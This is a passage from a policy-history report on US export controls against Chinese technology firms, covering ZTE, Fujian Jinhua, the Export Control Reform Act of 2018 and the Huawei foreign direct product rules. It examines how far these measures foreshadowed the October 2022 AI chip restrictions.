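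The ZTE case shows that, in any baseline with Trump as president, controls his officials were willing to impose might not have lasted. But it doesn't settle how he would have treated an AI chip ban. Trump gave up a punishment for one company's past conduct, which is easier to trade away than a rule meant to keep a technology from China's military.

### Congress objects and gives way

Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, tried to restore the ban with an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have reimposed the penalties if Trump lifted them. In June the Senate passed the bill with the amendment by 85 votes to 10, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes defense bill with measure that would kill Trump’s ZTE deal*. But senators were voting on the whole defense budget, so the result is weak evidence of how many would have fought for the ZTE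 ban alone.

In July, after heavy White House lobbying, negotiators from the two chambers took out the provision reimposing the ban on ZTE. Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE* (2018) gives the official excuse that reimposing the ban would cost the government the $1.3 billion it expected from the fine. One congressional source told the magazine that Democrats were happy to use this as cover. The final bill only barred the federal government from using ZTE and Huawei equipment. The Senate passed it 87–10, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*. Marco Rubio voted against the annual defense bill for the first time in his career, but Van Hollen voted for it.

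In 2018, Congress would evidently have backed a president who wanted to be tougher on Chinese technology companies, but it would not force a reluctant president to act. A baseline in which Congress imposes an AI chip ban against the White House's wishes is therefore plausible only if Congress changed after 2018.

### How Beijing read the ban

Beijing welcomed Trump's reversal, but it had already treated the ban as a warning. In late April, Xi toured technology sites in Hubei province and said China must "cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves", as quoted in Axios' *China sounds alarm on tech self-reliance* (2018). An editorial in the state magazine Beijing Review, *In the Face of Adversity* (2018), conceded that Chinese companies still relied heavily on foreign suppliers for chips.

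From April to July, the government-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published 35 articles on technologies that China had to import. CSET, which analyzed the series, found it unusually frank. The articles named the foreign suppliers and discussed what would happen if they cut China off. They also reported that many Chinese firms preferred foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. The ZTE ban gave those firms a commercial reason to reconsider, because it showed that a foreign government could stop deliveries of the parts they preferred.

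They had few alternatives at the time. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had only just mastered the 28 nm process and was at least five to ten years behind its foreign rivals, according to Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018).

China's 2014 chip plan had already made self-sufficiency a policy, and the ban made it more urgent. That urgency could have made further US controls more or less likely. American officials who wanted more controls could point to China's faster chip program as a growing threat, while their opponents could argue that controls had caused it, much as opponents had argued after China built TaihuLight with its own processors.

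### Fujian Jinhua: stopping a factory

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company set up to make DRAM chips. In just over two years, it hired about 1,000 people and built a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). It licensed its technology from United Microelectronics (UMC), a Taiwanese chip manufacturer.

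The American memory maker Micron said this technology was stolen. It alleged that former employees of a company it had acquired joined UMC and handed over Micron's secrets, which UMC then passed to Jinhua. Micron sued in California. WorldECR (2018) reported that a counter-suit in China led to a block on Micron sales there.

On October 30, 2018, BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List with a presumption of denial. Applied Materials' staff left the same day, and two other American equipment makers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, also recalled their engineers at once. The Dutch company ASML followed within days and abandoned work on a second production line, according to the American Journal of Transportation's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions*. Equipment deliveries stopped, and in November the site for a second factory stood empty.

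UMC also withdrew more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that production would halt by March 2019 as imported materials ran out. The listing may not explain all of this, since in November 2018 US prosecutors charged both UMC and Jinhua with stealing Micron's secrets, which gave UMC another reason to leave. But the equipment makers' departure alone would have made it very hard to run a new plant. The October 2022 rule exploited the same dependence on equipment makers by restricting both machines and the Americans who service them.

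### A new reason for a listing

BIS had earlier listed Chinese companies mostly for what they did with American goods, such as simulating nuclear weapons or reselling equipment to Iran. It listed Jinhua because of the harm the company might do to its American competitors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) argued that Jinhua's new production, probably based on American technology, threatened the "long term economic viability" of US suppliers of memory chips for military systems. Lawder (2018), in *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, described the fear that cheap chips could flood the market and put those suppliers out of business.

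The formal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), was much vaguer. It cited only a significant risk that Jinhua would become involved in activities that could harm national security, and mentioned neither the suppliers nor any theft. The regulations allow listings for future risks, but Hull, who ran BIS in 2019–20, recalled in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023) that listings almost always punished past conduct.

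The government did not have to prove the theft to list Jinhua, because the listing was based on a risk. It was therefore able to stop the factory long before the criminal case went to trial. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024, more than five years after the equipment makers had left.

The Jinhua case is good evidence that the controls on chipmaking equipment continued earlier policy. Four years before the October 2022 rule, the US government restricted equipment sales to hold back a Chinese chip plant, for reasons unrelated to AI. Its argument could apply to any Chinese chipmaker large enough to hurt an American supplier to the military, but Washington applied it selectively. As late as September 2025, the Congressional Research Service noted that ChangXin Memory Technologies, another Chinese memory maker, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

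The Jinhua case is much weaker evidence that a limit on AI chips was coming. The Jinhua listing protected an American chipmaker, Micron, while the A100 ban cut another, Nvidia, off from customers in China. An official concerned mainly with the survival of American suppliers would have had reason to support the listing and oppose the ban.

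## Did the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lead to chip controls?

The Export Control Reform Act was part of the defense bill that Trump signed on August 13, 2018, after negotiators had removed the ZTE ban. The Act gave export controls a permanent legal basis and required a continuing search for new technologies to restrict. Its supporters named AI and advanced semiconductors, so of the laws passed before 2022, it comes closest to a commitment to chip controls. But BIS chose not to use the Act's new procedure for the October 2022 rule, and most of the powers it used instead were older than the Act.

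### A permanent law for existing powers

The previous law, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired for the last time in 2001. For the next 17 years, presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. Kevin Wolf, who had signed the 2015 supercomputer listings as a Commerce official, co-wrote the analysis for the law firm after leaving government.

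The new Act has no expiry date. It left every existing regulation, license and listing in place, and Akin Gump concluded that exporters would notice little difference. BIS's investigators gained some powers, including the power to work abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act was the first export control law to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security. Under one provision, BIS must refuse exports that would do significant damage to the industries supplying the American military. BIS listed Jinhua eleven weeks after the Act became law, based on a similar worry.

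Section 1758, the part of the act that mattered most for new technologies, ordered the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that its control lists had missed.

### The fight over joint ventures

Section 1758 came out of a dispute about investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The sponsors of a bill to strengthen CFIUS wanted it to also review some deals in which an American company took its know-how into a joint venture abroad. AMD's 2016 license of processor technology to its Chinese joint ventures was roughly this kind of deal.

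The sponsors did not trust the export control system to catch such transfers. Hanke (2021), a former Senate aide who worked on the bill, said in *David Hanke Testimony* that the system had trouble stopping know-how from going overseas and keeping up with new technology. He was also concerned about mature technologies that export officials had downgraded as less sensitive, although American companies still had know-how in them that mattered for national security. This concern seems to be behind the word "foundational".

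Opponents answered that CFIUS would have to examine many harmless ventures but would still miss ordinary sales of the same know-how to Chinese companies, because it would review only investments. Congress therefore gave the job to the export control system, which can restrict a technology in any type of deal, and wrote section 1758 to make sure that officials did it.

### How the search is supposed to work

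The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) lays down the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments look for technologies that are essential to national security and not already on a control list. They draw on public and classified information, on what CFIUS has learned from its cases, and on BIS's advisory committees.
2. They consider whether other countries are developing the technology, whether a control would hold back its development in the United States, and whether a control would actually limit its spread.
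3. They give the public notice and a chance to comment.
4. BIS sets the control. It can choose how strict to be, but it must at least require a license for countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. In the meantime it can impose interim controls, for example by telling a single company that it needs a license.
5. The State Department proposes the control to the relevant international group, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the government decides whether national security justifies continuing alone.
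6. Commerce reports to Congress and to CFIUS at least every 180 days.

China is under an American arms embargo, so once officials had identified a technology, exporting it to anyone in China would normally need a license. Congress had chosen a country-wide control for these technologies four years before BIS applied one to AI chips.

But Congress also wrote exceptions, and one covers the sale of a finished product that a company generally offers to its customers. BIS may require a license for such a sale but does not have to. The Act defines "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Akin Gump took the exception to mean that Congress cared mainly about know-how that would help other countries make sensitive goods themselves, and less about the goods.

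The A100 was a finished product on general sale, so section 1758 would apparently not have required BIS to stop Nvidia from selling it in China, even if BIS had followed the section exactly and identified AI chips as an emerging technology. The mandate fits chipmaking equipment somewhat better, because a separate exception for equipment applies only if the buyer could not use it to produce critical technologies.

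### Two notices and a short list of controls

Congress had not defined "emerging" or "foundational", so BIS began by asking the public. In a notice of November 19, 2018, it listed 14 categories of emerging technology that it might control, including AI and machine learning, advanced computing and microprocessors, but also robotics, biotechnology, logistics and data analytics. BIS asked how to define these technologies, how far other countries had developed them, and how controls would affect American leadership.

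The notice shows that BIS was looking at AI and computing hardware almost four years before the October rule. It is weaker evidence that BIS planned to restrict either, because it listed most of the fields that looked important in 2018 and proposed no controls on any of them.

Industry groups urged BIS to keep any controls narrow. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, BIS had accepted this advice by the fall of 2019 and intended to restrict particular items instead of broad categories. This approach did not rule out a limit on AI chips, since the October 2022 threshold was also narrow.

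BIS took longer to act on foundational technologies. At a 2019 hearing, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee said BIS was actively working on rules for both emerging and foundational technologies. But BIS did not publish its notice on foundational technologies until August 27, 2020, two years after the Act, and it was still asking for help defining the term. It suggested looking at goods that it controlled only for military uses and military buyers in countries such as China, goods needed to develop weapons, and goods that foreign buyers were trying to obtain illegally.

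By June 2021 the Congressional Research Service could list only a few results. BIS had restricted software that automates the analysis of geospatial images and a type of chamber that can be used to handle biological weapons. It had proposed controlling software for machines that assemble DNA. It had also adopted several controls that the Wassenaar members had already agreed on, and described the items they covered as emerging technologies.

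Two of the Wassenaar controls concerned advanced chips. One covered software for making the masks, or stencils, that EUV machines use to print circuits, and the other covered technology for finishing wafers at the 5 nm node. In August 2022 BIS also published a rule on gate-all-around transistors, a design it considered the key to the next generation of chips.

None of this prevented a Chinese company from buying an A100. The control on geospatial software came closest to AI, and BIS imposed it through a procedure it had created in 2012, six years before the Act.

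### Complaints about the delay

*Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a June 2021 staff brief for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that BIS was significantly late in drawing up its list and had not made its method clear. Reuters' *US agency not doing its job to halt tech to China's military* quoted the brief's statement that the Commerce Department "has, to date, failed to carry out its responsibilities".

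The delay also weakened the screening of investments, because foreign investors would have to notify CFIUS of deals involving these technologies once they were listed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, a law firm's summary of the brief, adds that American companies could export the technologies freely in the meantime. BIS did adopt the two Wassenaar controls on chip production in October 2020, so the summary goes too far in saying that the agency had taken no further action after its August 2020 notice.

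Jeremy Pelter, BIS's acting head, answered the commission in September 2021. According to Export Compliance Daily (2021), he was willing to look for ways to go faster, but not to stop working with other countries just to publish controls sooner. Thirteen months later, BIS published the October rule on its own.

Pelter was a temporary head defending the agency's record, but the statement matches what BIS had been doing. It is good evidence that the section 1758 process was not about to produce a rule like the one of October 2022, so something else changed between the statement and that rule.

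Agreeing on controls with other countries then became even harder. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. Wolf (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, said Russia appeared to be blocking most updates to the control lists after its invasion of Ukraine. Wolf added that the group's mandate does not let it single out a country or restrict goods for reasons of strategic competition. A limit on AI chips for China alone could therefore not have come from Wassenaar. Section 1758 allowed BIS to act without the group, but BIS had rarely done so.

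After the October rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Michael McCaul, still complained that section 1758 had produced "zero foundational technology controls". It blamed a conflict of purpose at BIS, which belongs to a department whose job is to promote exports. It also argued that BIS had restricted advanced chips and supercomputers only after the discovery that American technology was helping China develop hypersonic weapons.

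McCaul wanted Congress to reorganize BIS, so he had a reason to make the agency look passive. The committee overstated its case in at least one respect when it wrote that another part of the Act, a review of the rules for countries under an arms embargo, had apparently achieved nothing. In April 2020 BIS extended its controls on military uses in China to cover military buyers, the change Akin Gump had expected the review to produce.

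### Which powers did BIS use in October 2022?

In the same Senate testimony, Wolf said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not relied on the Act's provisions on emerging and foundational technologies, section 1758, so that it would not have to seek public comments before publishing the rule. BIS confirmed this for chipmaking equipment in the notice of the rule, saying that it would not use section 1758, which would have included a comment period, because of an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It put both the equipment and the AI chips under a new "regional stability" control and cited the 2018 Act in general as its main authority.

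The Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement that federal agencies consult the public before they regulate, but section 1758 has its own comment requirement. BIS therefore had to issue the equipment controls outside that section to put them into force on the day it released them. It took comments afterwards, until December 12.

Most of the general powers were not new either. Akin Gump wrote in 2018 that BIS had always been able to impose controls without other countries joining, and that it would have had the same authority without section 1758. Wolf co-wrote that analysis and also gave the testimony, so the two represent one expert's view. But BIS's earlier practice supports that view for nearly everything BIS did in 2022.

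| What BIS did in 2022 | Power in the 2018 Act | Before the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses | Informing a company individually | Commerce did the same to Intel in 2014 |
| Restricted AI chips and equipment for China alone | Keeping a control list and requiring licenses | BIS had a formal procedure for such controls from 2012 |
| Tightened restrictions on 28 organizations | Keeping a list of foreign organizations | The Entity List dates from 1997 |
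| Limited help from Americans | Controlling American support for nuclear, missile and similar programs | BIS already had such rules, and the Act added only foreign military intelligence |
| Skipped prior public comment | Exemption for export controls | General administrative law exempts military and foreign affairs functions |
| Covered chips made abroad | Controlling goods under US jurisdiction | BIS applied this mainly to military and satellite goods |

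The last row is the least certain, because the main precedent, the action against Huawei, came only in 2020. Apart from that row, a government without the 2018 Act could probably have issued much the same rule under the old emergency powers.

The Act made the rule more secure. BIS no longer depended on a yearly renewal, and Congress exempted its decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, which would have made it harder for a chip company to sue. Japan and the Netherlands, by contrast, lacked the legal authority to copy much of the October rule, as Wolf (2023) pointed out in May 2023 in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*. But the United States had most of that authority before 2018, so having it does little to explain the rule's timing.

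### A mandate or a signal?

Wolf still treats the Act as relevant. He told the Senate that, whatever authority BIS had used, the October controls were "precisely the kind of controls discussed" in Congress in 2017 and 2018. On this view, BIS would sooner or later have carried out the mandate Congress had given it. Congress had ordered a permanent search for technologies to control, and advanced chips were an obvious candidate. It had also asked for a progress report twice a year and made a license requirement the default for exporting these technologies to China.

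Wolf had publicly supported the Act, so he may be inclined to see the October rule as its fulfillment. But there is also evidence from the time. In April 2018 Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill would close gaps through which "cutting-edge technology like artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" could reach Beijing.

Congress never settled what the new controls were for, which weakens this argument. Wolf makes this point too. Congress told BIS to find technologies essential to national security, but did not say what national security required when a product had no direct military use. Neither the Trump administration nor the Biden administration in its first year worked out a common answer. Without one, an official could not say whether an A100 in a Chinese data center was a threat or a healthy export.

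Opponents of an AI chip limit could have quoted the Act in their favor. Congress stated in it that American technological leadership depends on companies being competitive in world markets, and that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary. It added that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when other countries also supply the goods.

According to Wolf, the missing answer came in 2022, first with the controls on Russia and then with Sullivan's September speech about keeping the largest possible lead. Both were choices by the Biden administration that the Act did not require.

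Nazak Nikakhtar, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department for part of the first Trump term, gives the Act more credit. She told GZERO Media (2024) that AI "came to the forefront in many ways" after the Act made the need to control emerging technologies explicit. The 2018 notice supports her view, since it put AI on BIS's agenda within about three months of the Act. But Congress was becoming concerned about AI anyway. The defense bill that contained the Act also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so AI would probably have received much official attention without section 1758.

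Attention did not lead to a limit on AI chips while Nikakhtar was in office, and she later told Congress that the United States had "systematically failed to protect its most critical assets" (Nikakhtar, 2023). She put much of the blame on reforms from about 2009 to 2016, which she said had loosened the rules and were still in the regulations. Wolf, who helped run those reforms, would be unlikely to agree. But if she is right that the reforms survived the 2018 Act, the Act changed BIS's practices less than its supporters had hoped.

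For AI chips, then, the Act looks more like a signal of concern than a requirement that BIS impose controls. The case that it required controls is stronger for chipmaking, where section 1758 had at least begun to produce them. Left to itself, BIS would probably have kept adding chipmaking technologies a few at a time, as fast as the Wassenaar members could agree on them, and they could agree on very little after Russia invaded Ukraine.

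## How did the Huawei measures reach chips made outside the United States?

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List. Huawei could still get advanced chips made in Taiwan, because US export rules did not cover them. BIS then rewrote the foreign direct product rule in May 2020 and again in August, until it covered practically every chip Huawei could use, whoever designed the chip. In October 2022 BIS used the same kind of rule to keep foreign-made AI chips out of China.

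### The listing and its reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave as its official reason for the listing a 13-count indictment that accused Huawei of supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a license and of conspiring to obstruct the officials who enforce the sanctions. BIS listed Huawei together with 68 affiliates outside the United States, including its chip design company, HiSilicon, and set a presumption of denial for license applications to supply any of them. It added 46 more affiliates that August.

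ZTE had also broken the embargo on Iran but got off the list by settling. Huawei's restrictions grew tighter instead, so Iran was probably not the whole reason for them. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, experts believed the government also wanted to weaken Huawei in general. The company was selling equipment around the world for 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks, and officials feared this would help Chinese spies and saboteurs.

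Ford led the State Department bureau that had nominated Huawei for the list. In *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (2020), Ford gave three broader reasons for treating the company differently: technology theft, its ties to the Chinese military, and its role in surveillance. Ford added that Chinese strategists expected future wars to depend on AI running over 5G networks. AI was already part of the case against Huawei in 2020, but only as something the Chinese military might run over the company's networks.

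The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) softened the listing with a temporary general license, which it issued within a week and kept extending until August 2020. The license let companies keep existing Huawei networks running, support phones that customers already owned, and share information about security flaws. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) explains that the license was meant to give users time to switch to other suppliers. Some commenters said that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment. All 13 companies and trade associations that commented wanted BIS to keep the license, while the 12 individual and anonymous commenters were highly critical of it. BIS let it expire and kept only the part on security research.

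ZTE's temporary license in 2016 restored almost all of its previous trade. Huawei's temporary license was much narrower and left most new business restricted, so it doesn't explain why Huawei could still get advanced chips.

### Why the listing disappointed

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the first Huawei controls were "a humbling experience" for the Trump administration, because they hurt the company far less than officials had expected and promised. Suppliers argued that their goods were not American exports because they were never shipped from the United States.

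The suppliers had a point, because an Entity List entry restricts only goods that are under US export rules. In 2019 a product came under those rules mainly if it was of American origin, contained more than a set share of controlled American content, or was covered by the foreign direct product rule. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain almost nothing American, because the American contribution is mostly in the machines that made it and the software that engineers used to design it.

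Hull, who ran BIS at the time, later testified that companies could get around the listing by moving production offshore. If BIS had done nothing more, it would have rewarded suppliers for leaving the United States.

Ford wrote that the listing's presumption of denial did not mean the government intended to refuse every sale, and BIS later licensed some of Huawei's suppliers. He considered it a major benefit that officials could see for the first time what Huawei was buying from American industry. But suppliers of foreign-made chips had nothing to report when they needed no license, so the listing neither stopped those sales nor revealed them to officials.

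In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce publicly complained, in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, that Huawei was still designing chips with American software and ordering them from foreign foundries that used American equipment. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross accused Huawei of exploiting the rules and said this was not how "a responsible global corporate citizen behaves". The department responded by changing the rules, which suggests that much of what Huawei had been doing was legal.

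### What the foreign direct product rule covered before

The foreign direct product rule already existed, but BIS had used it for a narrow range of goods. The notice of the May 2020 change in the Federal Register (2020) lists three conditions that a product had to meet under the earlier rule. The American technology or software behind the product had to belong to a restricted class. BIS had to control the product itself for national security reasons or class it as a military or satellite item. The product also had to be going to a country that the rule covered.

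The rule was meant to stop a foreign company from using American know-how to make products such as missile parts and then selling them to an adversary. A phone processor was not sensitive in this sense, so it did not meet the second condition. TSMC could therefore make one for Huawei on American machines without the US government's permission.

### May 2020: chips that Huawei designed

On May 15, 2020, BIS added a version of the rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates. It no longer mattered whether the product was sensitive, and the buyer took the place of the destination country. A foreign-made chip now needed a license if it met three conditions:

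- the factory used essential equipment, including testing equipment, that was itself a product of certain American technology or software;
- Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced the design;
- the seller knew that the chip was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

A parallel provision covered the design itself, if Huawei had created it with American software.

HiSilicon's engineers in Shenzhen used American software to design processors for Huawei phones. They sent the designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which made the chips partly on American machines and shipped them to Huawei in China. Before May 2019, none of these steps needed an American license. The listing then required American companies to get a license before sending HiSilicon anything new, but HiSilicon kept using American software and TSMC could still deliver the chips.

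The May 2020 change stopped the delivery. TSMC's equipment met the first condition, HiSilicon's design met the second, and TSMC knew its customer. TSMC now needed a license that BIS would normally refuse, even though every step took place outside the United States. BIS gave foundries 120 days to finish and ship chips already in production.

### August 2020: chips that anyone designed

In June 2020 Huawei could still buy standard chips. Suppose a Taiwanese company designed a similar phone processor to sell to any phone maker, and TSMC made it on the same machines. Huawei could order this chip without a US license because the design was not its own. An American company that made an equivalent chip in the United States would have needed a license to sell it to Huawei.

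BIS acknowledged that this was unfair to American suppliers. One commenter suggested fixing it by letting American companies sell Huawei ordinary chips that were also available abroad. BIS instead restricted the foreign suppliers as well.

On August 17 BIS removed the condition about Huawei's design. Sellers now needed a license whenever Huawei took part in the sale, for example as buyer, intermediary or end user, or whenever they knew that the chip would go into anything that Huawei made, bought or ordered. The second test covered a chip sold to a supplier that put it in a camera for Huawei. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020), Ross said that Huawei had been working through third parties. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* quotes the State Department as saying that the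 change was also meant to stop sales of "off-the-shelf" chips.

| From | Processor of HiSilicon's design | Standard processor of another company's design |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2019 | TSMC needs no license to supply Huawei | The seller needs no license |
| May 15, 2020 | License, with a presumption of denial; chips already in production can ship until September 14 | The seller still needs no license |
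| August 17, 2020 | License, with a presumption of denial if the chip can support 5G | The same |

BIS would now decide case by case on chips that could support only 4G or older networks, but it made no other allowance for simple technology. An industry association asked BIS to exempt certain radio and signal chips made at old nodes such as 28, 65 and 130 nm, which the association called much less critical for security. BIS refused, saying that the government had considered a technical cutoff before the May rule and had decided to review all transactions with Huawei instead.

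In 2020 officials considered restricting chips according to how advanced they were, but chose to restrict chips sold to Huawei instead. The AI chip limit of October 2022 was the kind of technical restriction they had rejected, and it applied to every buyer in China.

BIS had also acted much faster than in the supercomputer case. It took over four years to add the false name used by the National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, but only 15 months to list Huawei, find the gaps and rewrite the rule twice. The method of evasion was known in both cases. The most likely explanation is that the Trump administration had publicly staked much more on hurting Huawei.

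### The cost to TSMC and Huawei

A US rule on goods from Taiwan works only if the Taiwanese manufacturer obeys it, and TSMC could lose a major customer by obeying. According to Gizchina's *Huawei Contributed $5.1 Billion In Revenue To TSMC In 2019* (2020), Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple and accounted for 14 percent of its revenue, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

TSMC complied with the US measures. Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020) reported that TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May. Shipments ended in mid-September, and the company said it would sell Huawei nothing in the fourth quarter, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020). Counterpoint Research had expected TSMC to feel compelled to comply because it depended on American equipment and had shares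 listed in the United States.

TSMC coped easily with losing Huawei's business. On its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), its chief financial officer said some short-term impact was "inevitable", but the company still expected to grow by more than 20 percent that year. Three months later, on its *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), TSMC raised the forecast to about 30 percent. It expected fourth-quarter revenue of $12.4 billion to $12.7 billion without Huawei, up from $12.1 billion in the third quarter. Other customers wanted the capacity for 5G phones and high-performance computing.

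TSMC's continued growth was partly luck. If the chip market had been weak, the same rule could have left expensive factories idle, and TSMC would have had more reason to resist. Officials who later planned the AI chip controls could still point to a leading foreign manufacturer that had given up a seventh of its business to comply with the US rule and kept growing.

Huawei had no comparable replacement for TSMC, and its phone business suffered badly. In November 2020, two months after the last shipments, it sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. The Congressional Research Service cites the sale as an example of how Chinese companies restructure to get around the Entity List. Huawei reportedly moved some of its research teams and technology to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, so it could work with American suppliers again. The new rule extended the controls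 to foreign production, but only for buyers that BIS had named.

### Britain's change of mind

The rule also affected Huawei's network business. Britain had decided to allow Huawei in its telecommunications system, but on July 14, 2020, it reversed that decision and announced that it would remove the company from its 5G networks by 2027. Hull testified that the British government had cited the foreign direct product rule as a reason, and he counted the reversal among the rule's "almost immediate dividends".

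Hull had helped to run the policy and had reason to stress its successes, but the dates fit this account. The May change was enough to sway Britain, since the August change was still a month away. A network operator needs spare parts and upgrades for years, so it would presumably worry about a supplier that had just lost access to the factory that made its chips.

For the Trump administration, this was a success against the 5G threat that had motivated much of the campaign. It also showed that a restriction on chips could change allied governments' policies on Chinese technology, even though the restriction did not directly concern their own exports.

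### An exception that became a habit

Kevin Wolf sees the Huawei measure as a sharp break from past practice. He told WIRED that the government had previously used the rule to enforce arms controls shared by many countries. Against Huawei, the rule covered items that were not sensitive, were not on the control list and "had nothing to do with any AI". The text of the rule largely supports him. Some of the American technology and software that triggered it came from the least restricted classes on the control list, and the finished chip did not have to be on the list.

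Wolf is right about the purpose, but the measure did affect AI chips. The May change covered anything HiSilicon designed, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In August BIS listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, 22 of which were cloud computing businesses, which rent out computing power. After that, even a foreign supplier would generally have needed a license to sell those businesses an AI chip. But this was a side effect of restricting Huawei as a whole, and a Chinese cloud company that was not on the list could still buy the same chip.

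According to Wolf, "everybody thought that would be the end" of this use of the rule. Alan Estevez, who took over BIS in the spring of 2022, says officials later used the rule "like candy", or at least threatened to. They applied it to Russia that year, and then to China's supercomputers and AI chips.

The two remarks are compatible. If specialists in 2020 saw the Huawei measure as a one-off, it cannot have been the first step of a plan to restrict AI chips. It did make such a plan easier for the next group of officials by giving them a proven method, though they had their own reasons for wanting to use it. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the time and later became an official under Biden. He told The Wire China that his group had noticed that the United States held a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration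 had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

### Could the AI chip ban have worked without the Huawei precedent?

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a license requirement for exports from American territory would not have covered them, just as the 2019 listing did not cover HiSilicon's phone processors.

Nvidia is an American company, however, so BIS could pressure it directly, as it did with its letter of August 2022, weeks before issuing the new versions of the foreign direct product rule. A company that needs BIS's goodwill for future licenses is unlikely to test whether a shipment from Taiwan falls outside such a letter. Since Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, the ban could probably have started without the Huawei precedent.

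Keeping the American limit effective would have been harder. A Chinese AI chip designer such as Cambricon could have designed a chip above the limit and had TSMC make it, as HiSilicon did in 2019. A foreign competitor of Nvidia could have done the same and sold the chip to the customers Nvidia had lost. To prevent this, BIS needed a rule that covered foreign-made chips. According to The Wire China, the officials who planned the controls intended to use the foreign direct product rule to stop companies elsewhere from selling AI chips to China too.

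US officials would have had other ways to reach chips made abroad even if nobody had tried the rule on Huawei. BIS could have put AI chips on the control list for national security reasons. They would then have counted as sensitive under the older rule, which might have covered many of them, provided the American technology behind them was also in a restricted class. In 2022 BIS instead chose a "regional stability" control and wrote a new version of the rule. Washington could also have asked Taiwan to impose its own controls, but its talks with Japan and the Netherlands about chipmaking equipment were going slowly at the time, and a similar request to Taiwan might have taken just as long.

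Without the Huawei measures, the US government would mainly have lacked experience. BIS had learned from them that rules based on US content miss most foreign-made chips, that a rule covering the buyer's own designs leaves standard chips available, and that TSMC would comply. Getting from Huawei's listing to the August 2020 rule took 15 months. Learning the same lessons with AI chips might have delayed controls by up to a year or so, though probably less if the government was already determined to keep those chips from all of China.

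The Huawei precedent also influenced some parts of the October 2022 rule more than others. The controls on the 28 named organizations closely followed the Huawei model and look like the next use of an existing tool. For AI chips, BIS borrowed only the claim of authority over chips made in foreign factories. The Huawei case made a China-wide limit practical, but it was not a reason to refuse an A100 to a Chinese company that had done nothing wrong.

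## How far did the first Trump administration go against China's chipmakers?

The Huawei rules of 2020 cut one Chinese customer off from advanced chips but did much less to stop China from making them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now needed a license to make Huawei's chips on American machines, but it could still make chips for other customers and, at first, keep buying the machines. To hold back Chinese chipmaking in general, Washington had to restrict the equipment or the factories, and the Trump administration tried both. It persuaded the Dutch government to keep the most advanced machine out of China. It restricted SMIC only near the end of its term, with a listing that did not block most of the company's purchases.

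### The machine that the Netherlands did not deliver

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American rules would cover the Dutch-built machine if US-made components made up more than 25 percent of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that they did not.

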